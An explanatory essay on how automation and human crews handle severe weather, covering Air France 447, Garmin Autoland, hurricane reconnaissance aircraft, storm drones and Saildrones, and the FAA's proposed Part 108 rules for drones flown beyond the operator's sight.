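Air France 447 illustrates the risk of relying on a resting pilot. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already in a deep stall. With a reduced crew, one co-pilot would have faced the first minute alone. The accident is weaker evidence that a second pilot solves the problem, because there were two in the cockpit. The second co-pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend. The BEA judged that his instructions were imprecise but would have been sufficient in the short term if the other pilot had followed them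 fully.

Suppose a pilot becomes too ill to fly once in every million flying hours, and airlines fly 10 million hours a year with one pilot at the controls. About ten times a year, nobody in the cockpit would be able to fly the aircraft until the resting pilot arrived. The autopilot could probably keep the aircraft level for those minutes on a calm night, but it might disconnect in a storm, particularly if the weather caused the emergency.

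In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study came out that summer, EASA paused its work towards single-pilot flight in large airliners. AFM.aero, in *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), attributed the pause to the safety concerns and opposition from pilots' unions, and expected Airbus to continue its research. EASA wants new cockpit technology before it reconsiders, which would probably include ways to monitor the pilot's health and keep the aircraft safe if the pilot stops responding.

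### Garmin's emergency landing system

Some small aircraft already have a system for that emergency, Garmin Autoland, which can take over when a pilot stops responding or a passenger presses a button. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, sends messages to air traffic control in a synthetic voice, lands and stops the aircraft. Automatic landing systems on airliners need a crew to choose the runway, prepare the aircraft and watch the landing.

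Autoland made its first landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, near Denver, Colorado, and nobody was hurt. The aircraft, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 turboprop built in 1984, had been fitted with the system that February, according to King Air Magazine. The aircraft lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, where the thin air can make people pass out within minutes, and the system activated automatically. Both pilots were conscious. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reported that, after some initial confusion, they left the system on because of the complex flying conditions and monitored it until the aircraft landed.

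*King Air B200 Lands after Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes the operator praising the pilots' "exceptional judgment". The landing is good evidence that the system can complete a real emergency flight, but the pilots could have intervened, so it didn't test what happens when nobody can. One success is also very weak evidence of reliability, because by the exact formula used earlier for a single storm, it rules out only failure rates above 95%.

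In Colorado, the automation took over while the pilots still had time to check what it was doing. The reverse happened on Air France 447 over the Atlantic, when the automation handed control to pilots who had no time to prepare. An automated takeover is safer when the system's sensors are working properly. If ice blocked the speed probes, an emergency landing system could receive the same bad data as the autopilot, without a pilot to recognise it.

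A hurricane would also leave an automatic landing system with fewer places to land. If an aircraft had enough fuel for another 200 nautical miles, and hurricane winds and heavy rain covered every suitable airport within that distance, the system could choose only the least bad runway. It can help an incapacitated crew reach the ground, but somebody still has to keep the flight away from the storm while other airports are within reach.

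## Aircraft and sea drones sent into hurricanes on purpose

Two American organisations fly aircraft into hurricanes every season to take measurements for forecasters. NOAA has two WP-3D Orions (P-3s), four-engine turboprops entering their 50th year of service. The Air Force Reserve's 53rd Weather Reconnaissance Squadron flies the WC-130J, a version of the Hercules transport plane. In 2025 the P-3s made 53 passes through an eyewall, the ring of violent wind and rain around a hurricane's calm eye, according to NOAA's *Aircraft and uncrewed systems team up to forecast, study tropical cyclones*. The squadron flew 927.9 hours that year (Losurdo, 2025, *Hurricane Hunters wrap up 2025 season*).

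### Crossing an eyewall

An aircraft flies relative to the air around it, so a strong but steady wind carries it along without straining its wings. To fly straight across the wind, pilots point the nose partly into it, which they call crabbing. The angle they need is given by:

sin(angle) = crosswind / airspeed

A CBS News reporter aboard a P-3 described the plane flying toward an eyewall with its nose pointed 10 to 15 degrees away from its path over the ground. At an airspeed of 200 knots, that means a crosswind of about 35 to 52 knots. *The Hunters*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, describes angles of up to 45 degrees near the eye, which would take a crosswind of about 141 knots at the same airspeed.

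Sudden changes in the wind are far more dangerous. When an aircraft flies into an updraft with a sharp edge, the extra load on it, in multiples of gravity (g), is roughly:

extra load = 5 × ρ × V × w / (2 × L)

Here ρ is the air density, V the airspeed, w the speed of the updraft and L the aircraft's weight per square metre of wing. The 5 is a typical value for how quickly a wing's lift increases with the angle at which it meets the air. At 200 knots (103 metres per second), with an air density of 1 kilogram per cubic metre and 4,000 newtons of weight per square metre of wing, an updraft of 10 metres per second adds about 0.6 g. AOPA describes updrafts of 6,000 feet a minute, or 30 metres per second. If an updraft that strong had a perfectly sharp edge, it would add almost 2 g to the normal 1 g, bringing a P-3 to about its rated limit of 3 g. Most updrafts build over some distance, so the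 aircraft starts rising with the air before the updraft reaches full strength.

Flying slower reduces the load but brings the aircraft closer to a stall, so crews try to stay within a narrow range of speeds. *O'Dark Thirty*, an account of a NOAA flight, describes pushing the power levers forward when the speed drops below 190 knots and pulling them back when it passes 230.

People do most of this work by hand. On a P-3, two pilots steer while a flight engineer works the power levers and a flight director, a meteorologist, guides them using the radar. In the Air Force's WC-130J, the pilots split the job. One told Jessee (*Into the storm*) that he needed both hands on the controls to enter Hurricane Milton's eyewall, while the other pilot worked the throttles.

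The autopilot's role is less clear. In a video from the eye of Hurricane Erin, a WC-130J's voice warning system announces "autopilot" and "check altitude", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hurricane Hunters Fly into Erin’s Eye, Deploy New Weather Research Tech*. That could mean the autopilot had just disconnected, but it doesn't show whether the autopilot or a pilot was flying in the eyewall. There is a good reason not to let an autopilot hold a fixed altitude there. In an updraft, it would push the nose down and gain speed, which would make the next gust hit harder. AOPA describes pilots who instead hold the nose at a steady angle, with the engines at idle, and let the updraft carry them up.

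Commander Scott Price, a former P-3 pilot, told the National Weather Service that an eyewall crossing is impossible to simulate accurately, so pilots do most of their storm training in real storms. Unlike private drivers and airline pilots, they regularly practice in the conditions where they are most needed.

### Hurricane Hugo, 1989

On 15 September 1989, a NOAA P-3 entered Hurricane Hugo at 1,500 feet, close to the most intense part of the eyewall, according to the National Academies. It hit what later analysis identified as a tornado-like vortex inside the eyewall. One of the four engines failed, and the flight engineer, Steve Wade, shut it down. The aircraft rolled right and began to descend. The Miami Herald (1989) reported that Gerry McKim, one of the pilots, later said the shaking had made it impossible to see the instruments.

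The pilots levelled the aircraft in the eye. The cockpit meter showed that the aircraft had taken 5.5 g upwards and 3.5 g downwards, above its ratings of 3 g and 2 g, according to Weather Underground's *Hunting Hugo, Part 7*, a first-hand account by the flight's meteorologist. Part of the de-icing equipment was hanging loose beside a second engine, which was close to overheating.

Low altitude had left very little time to recover. In a downdraft of 6,000 feet a minute, an aircraft at 1,500 feet reaches the sea in 15 seconds. From 10,000 feet, about the altitude at which NOAA's P-3s now cross eyewalls, it would take 100 seconds.

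Weather Underground's *Hunting Hugo, Part 8* describes how the crew, looking for a way out, circled and climbed inside the eye and asked an Air Force crew to fly in and inspect the damage they couldn't see themselves. They followed the Air Force aircraft out through the northeast side, the weakest part of the eyewall, and landed in Barbados without injuries, according to NOAA's *25th Anniversary of a ‘hairy hop’ into Hurricane Hugo*.

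The flight is evidence both for and against relying on people. The pilots couldn't read their instruments for a few seconds, while a computer connected directly to the sensors would still have had the data. But no emergency procedure would have told a computer to wait in the eye and ask another crew to take a look. Engineers found surprisingly little damage, which they credited to luck and a tough airframe, according to Weather Underground's *Hunting Hugo, Part 9*. The aircraft still missed the rest of the season, which left NOAA with one P-3.

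### Hurricane Melissa, 2025

Hurricane Melissa was a Category 5 storm when it approached Jamaica in October 2025. *'Hurricane Hunters' who flew into eye of Melissa had to turn back* (El-Bawab, 2025) reports that an Air Force crew turned back on 28 October after meeting what the squadron called "forces stronger than normal", and that another flight had left the storm early the day before. The aircraft needed an inspection before it could fly into the storm again. Flight-tracking data suggested that NOAA crews had also returned early because of turbulence, according to *Air Force Crew Forced Back to Base by Excessive Turbulence* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025).

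These crews could return to Curaçao, well outside the storm, and had plenty of fuel to get there, unlike an airliner running low on fuel near a storm-hit destination. Labadens explains in *There and Back Again* that a WC-130J can stay up for almost 18 hours and that a typical storm mission lasts 10 to 12.

Crews don't always turn back in time. During Hurricane Ian in 2022, turbulence moved a WC-130J up and down by 3,500 feet in just over two minutes and exceeded its g limits, Coffee or Die reported. The Air Force temporarily grounded the aircraft after it returned.

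The long-term record is still good. Aerospace America reports that only one WC-130 hurricane hunter has crashed, an earlier version of the aircraft that vanished in Typhoon Bess in 1974 with six people aboard. A single season is much weaker evidence, because NOAA's 53 passes without a loss are compatible with a risk of up to 5.5% per pass, even if every pass were independent. Crews could also leave a storm, so the record doesn't show that the aircraft could survive whatever a hurricane did to them.

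### Above the storm

Between 2010 and 2016, NASA and NOAA used a Global Hawk, a large jet-powered drone designed for military surveillance, to fly over hurricanes at around 55,000 to 60,000 feet. It could stay up for about a day, far longer than a crewed aircraft. The drone took off, flew a stored route and landed by itself. Its remote pilots had no control stick and changed the route with a keyboard and mouse, over a satellite link. If that link failed, the drone followed a backup route that the pilots had loaded in advance.

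The Global Hawk stayed out of the eyewall. NASA required it to keep a minimum distance above or to the side of the tallest storm towers, because severe turbulence can extend beyond the visible cloud. The National Academies reported strong radar echoes up to 14 kilometres (46,000 feet) in Hurricane Hugo. A Global Hawk at 55,000 feet would have cleared them by 9,000 feet, but a taller tower could have forced it to go around.

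These rules worked only if someone could see the towers growing and change the route in time. A drone that lost its link would follow its stored route using increasingly outdated weather information.

### Inside the eyewall

NOAA releases small drones from a P-3 aircraft to fly where crews won't, in the lowest part of the storm, just above the sea. The Altius-600, made by the defence company Anduril, flew in Hurricane Ian for about 100 minutes in 2022 and met winds of 216 mph.

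The more recent S0, made by the Colorado company Black Swift Technologies, weighs about 3 pounds. The crew drop it in a tube, a parachute opens, and the drone extends its wings and dives into the storm by itself, according to Autonomy Global's *Rugged Autonomous Drones Built for The World’s Toughest Environments*. Its first storm flight, into Hurricane Tammy in October 2023, lasted 71 minutes and went as low as 100 feet, NOAA reported. Onboard software, operators on the P-3, or both can control it.

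The S0 then flew for 105 minutes in Hurricane Helene in 2024 and recorded a 228 mph wind at 1,500 feet, according to NOAA's *Record breaking drone flight gathers critical data inside Hurricane Helene*. It kept its link to the P-3 over 169 miles, compared with a record of 10 miles ten years earlier. In Hurricane Melissa it flew for 120 minutes. The longest link in 2025 was 247 miles, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *NOAA Integrates S0 UAS Data into Hurricane Forecasting System* (2026).

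A 3-pound aircraft can fly in a 228 mph wind by drifting with it. A drone drifting with a 150-knot wind around an eye 20 nautical miles across would complete a circle of about 63 nautical miles in 25 minutes, or almost five circles in two hours. In 2026, NOAA flew two pairs of S0 drones in Hurricane Lala, one drone above the other in each pair, according to ECO Magazine's *NOAA and Black Swift Technologies Achieve Dual-Altitude Drone Flight in Hurricane Lala*. In one of the two flight patterns, the operators steered the drones along the wind around the eyewall.

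Gusts affect a slow drone more than a fast aircraft. An updraft of 10 metres per second tilts the oncoming air by about 5 degrees for a P-3 flying at 103 metres per second, but by 27 degrees for a drone flying at 20 metres per second, which is enough to stall most wings. The drone may drop or tumble before its software recovers. This would terrify passengers, but for the S0 it might mean only a few seconds of poor data.

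NOAA counted 17 successful S0 flights in 2025, with more than 18 hours of data from four storms. The summary doesn't include the number of failed launches, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Even if none of the 17 had failed, a true failure rate of up to 16% would be statistically plausible.

A fairly high failure rate would still be affordable. If each drone costs C and a share f of them fail before they collect useful data, the cost of each successful flight is:

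C / (1 − f)

Losing one drone in five raises the cost of the data by only 25%, and NOAA doesn't recover the drones from the sea anyway. Low cost was one reason NOAA chose the S0, according to DroneXL (2025).

The drones' measurements are valuable enough to justify losing the drones. NOAA's *New drone data improves hurricane intensity forecasts* reports that the agency planned to use S0 data in its hurricane forecasting model for the first time in the 2026 season, after tests showed the data could improve intensity forecasts by 10%. Unmanned Systems Technology describes those tests as retrospective, meaning researchers reran forecasts of past storms.

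### On the sea surface

On 30 September 2021, an uncrewed vessel about 23 feet long, built by the Californian company Saildrone, sailed into Hurricane Sam, a Category 4 storm. It met winds of over 120 mph and waves of about 50 feet, and sent back video. Saildrone had given it a shorter, stronger sail for hurricanes. People on land decided to send it into the storm and chose its waypoints, and the vessel steered itself between them.

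Later missions combined several kinds of machine. In 2023, NOAA used an Altius-600, an S0 and a Saildrone together in Hurricane Tammy, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *First Collocated Drone Mission into a Hurricane* (2023). In 2025, NOAA and its partners deployed 80 underwater gliders and eight C-Stars, small vessels made by Oshen. NOAA reported that C-Stars sailed through Humberto and Melissa and became the first uncrewed surface vessels to meet a Category 5 hurricane.

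Long missions at sea still need a lot of human attention. From April to November 2026, the US Coast Guard tested six larger Saildrone vessels on the Great Lakes. People in control centres across three time zones piloted them around the clock, mainly to keep them clear of other boats, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026). A drone in a hurricane over the open ocean has fewer vessels to avoid, because most ships have left.

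The table compares who decides what. The lost-link entries for the small drones and the Saildrone are based on how these craft work, not on reported failures.

| Machine | What it does by itself | What people decide | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk | Flies a stored route, takes off and lands | Detours around storm towers | Follows a contingency route |
| Altius-600 and S0 | Starts flying after release and keeps itself stable | Where to release it and what to sample | Can fly on, but its data may be lost |
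| Saildrone | Sails between waypoints | The waypoints and when to enter a storm | Can continue to its stored waypoints |

### What a taxi or an airliner could copy

These uncrewed machines carry no passengers, so their operators can accept violent motion and the loss of the machine. The machines also have mostly empty space around them, so an S0 can drift a mile off course and still measure useful wind, whereas a self-driving taxi may hit a cyclist if it drifts one metre. The small drones don't have to land safely, which is the hardest part of flying near a hurricane for an airliner.

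The Saildrone handles water very differently from a robotaxi, though it might look like the closest match because it travels on the surface and has nobody aboard. It floats, can right itself after rolling over, and works normally in water that would carry away a small car. A car that drifts has already failed, but a Saildrone that stops making progress can drift until the weather improves.

The crewed flights are a closer comparison for airliners. Exceptional strength explains less of their success than one might expect, since American rules require large airliners to withstand at least 2.5 g, not far below the P-3's 3 g. The research crews also have practice, a specialist reading the radar, and a cabin where everyone is strapped in before the plane enters the eyewall. An airline couldn't reproduce all of that for 180 passengers, and it would gain nothing by trying when it could cancel the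 flight.

Some of these methods carry over to robotaxis. Research crews plan their exit before they enter, look for the weakest part of the storm and leave when the forces get too strong. A robotaxi operator could refuse any trip for which the car had no dry route out, and recall its cars when they began to have trouble, before any got stuck. Once the wind had dropped, it could also send a cheap drone to check a flooded underpass instead of a car.

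### Losing the link over a city

A civil drone needs a plan for when it loses its control link, and the plan has to work above houses and roads. The usual options are to continue to the destination, return to base, circle while trying to reconnect, or land at a site chosen in advance. A storm can change the conditions that each option depends on.

Returning to base may take much longer than the outward flight. The time to cover a distance d at an airspeed V against a headwind W is:

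t = d / (V − W)

A drone with an airspeed of 60 mph and a 30 mph tailwind covers five miles in just over three minutes. Returning against the same wind takes ten. If the wind strengthens to 50 mph, the return takes half an hour, and the battery may not last that long. It would be better to land the drone at a site downwind, provided that someone had already chosen one and it wasn't flooded.

A failed phone mast could also send a whole fleet home at once. If 100 drones return to one landing pad and each needs 30 seconds to land, landing them all takes 50 minutes. The drones need separate routes and heights to avoid collisions, and several places to land.

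Remotely piloted cargo aircraft face the same problem, but they are heavier and carry more energy. In 2023, the Californian company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo plane, with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised. An aircraft that size can handle much stronger winds than a delivery drone, but it needs a runway, and a crash could kill people on the ground. If it lost its link to the pilot and couldn't use the planned airport, its onboard system would have to choose another airport and land without help.

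Offshore flights avoid some of this risk. In November 2026, the FAA authorised a drone made by Skyways to fly from Louisiana to a Shell oil platform in the Gulf, beyond the operator's sight. The flight will include a pipeline inspection and a simulated delivery, according to RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026). After a hurricane, a similar flight could inspect a platform before a crew returned.

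### Part 108

Most commercial drone operators in the United States must keep their aircraft in sight or get a waiver. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, points out that this is a serious limitation in disasters, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight.

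An executive order had called for a final version of the FAA's Part 108 rule by early 2026, but the rule was still under federal review on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. It had been at the White House since 10 July, and the legal deadline was 7 December. The final text could differ from the proposal.

The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds, generally flying below 400 feet, and doesn't allow them to carry people, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). It would therefore exclude air taxis and cargo planes the size of a Caravan.

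Manufacturers would set limits for each drone, including its speed, range and weather, and operators would have to stay within them, as the law firm Pillsbury (2025) explains. The FAA wouldn't set a common weather limit. Car companies define an operational design domain in a similar way. Leaving the limits to manufacturers makes sense for a rule that covers both 5-pound and 1,000-pound aircraft, but it relies on the industry's test standards to stop a manufacturer from setting limits that are too optimistic.

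Operators would also need to measure the wind at the right height. A common approximation for open country is that wind speed grows with the seventh root of height, so a steady wind of 20 knots at the standard 33 feet becomes about 29 knots at 400 feet. A delivery drone with a 25-knot wind limit could therefore be legal to fly at rooftop height but over its limit at 400 feet.

The proposal requires operators to ensure adequate communications coverage and have a procedure for when it fails, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. An operator that relied on mobile phone masts might have to stop flying after a hurricane, when people most needed deliveries of medicine.

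The proposal would allow one person to supervise several drones but sets no single ratio. The FAA would judge such plans case by case. A delivery company with the simpler of two types of approval could have up to 100 drones active at once. Flight coordinators, who oversee the flights, wouldn't need a pilot certificate. The FAA reasons that the industry increasingly relies on technology instead of human intervention to keep flights safe (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). Pilots' associations, including AOPA and ALPA, object to the lighter training requirements and other parts of the proposal, according to FLYING's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*.

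A more useful safeguard is that companies couldn't assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). The limit could be much lower in an emergency. If a sudden storm requires a decision for every drone, each decision takes 45 seconds and the drones have five minutes of spare battery, one coordinator can handle only six. The same person might comfortably watch 30 on a calm day. A coordinator could handle more drones in a storm if they could choose safe landing places by themselves, but the company would have to show that they can do this in strong wind.

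Operators would also have to report each drone's flight hours, unplanned landings, and losses of control or communication. Combined with weather records, these reports would show how often drones came down early in strong wind.
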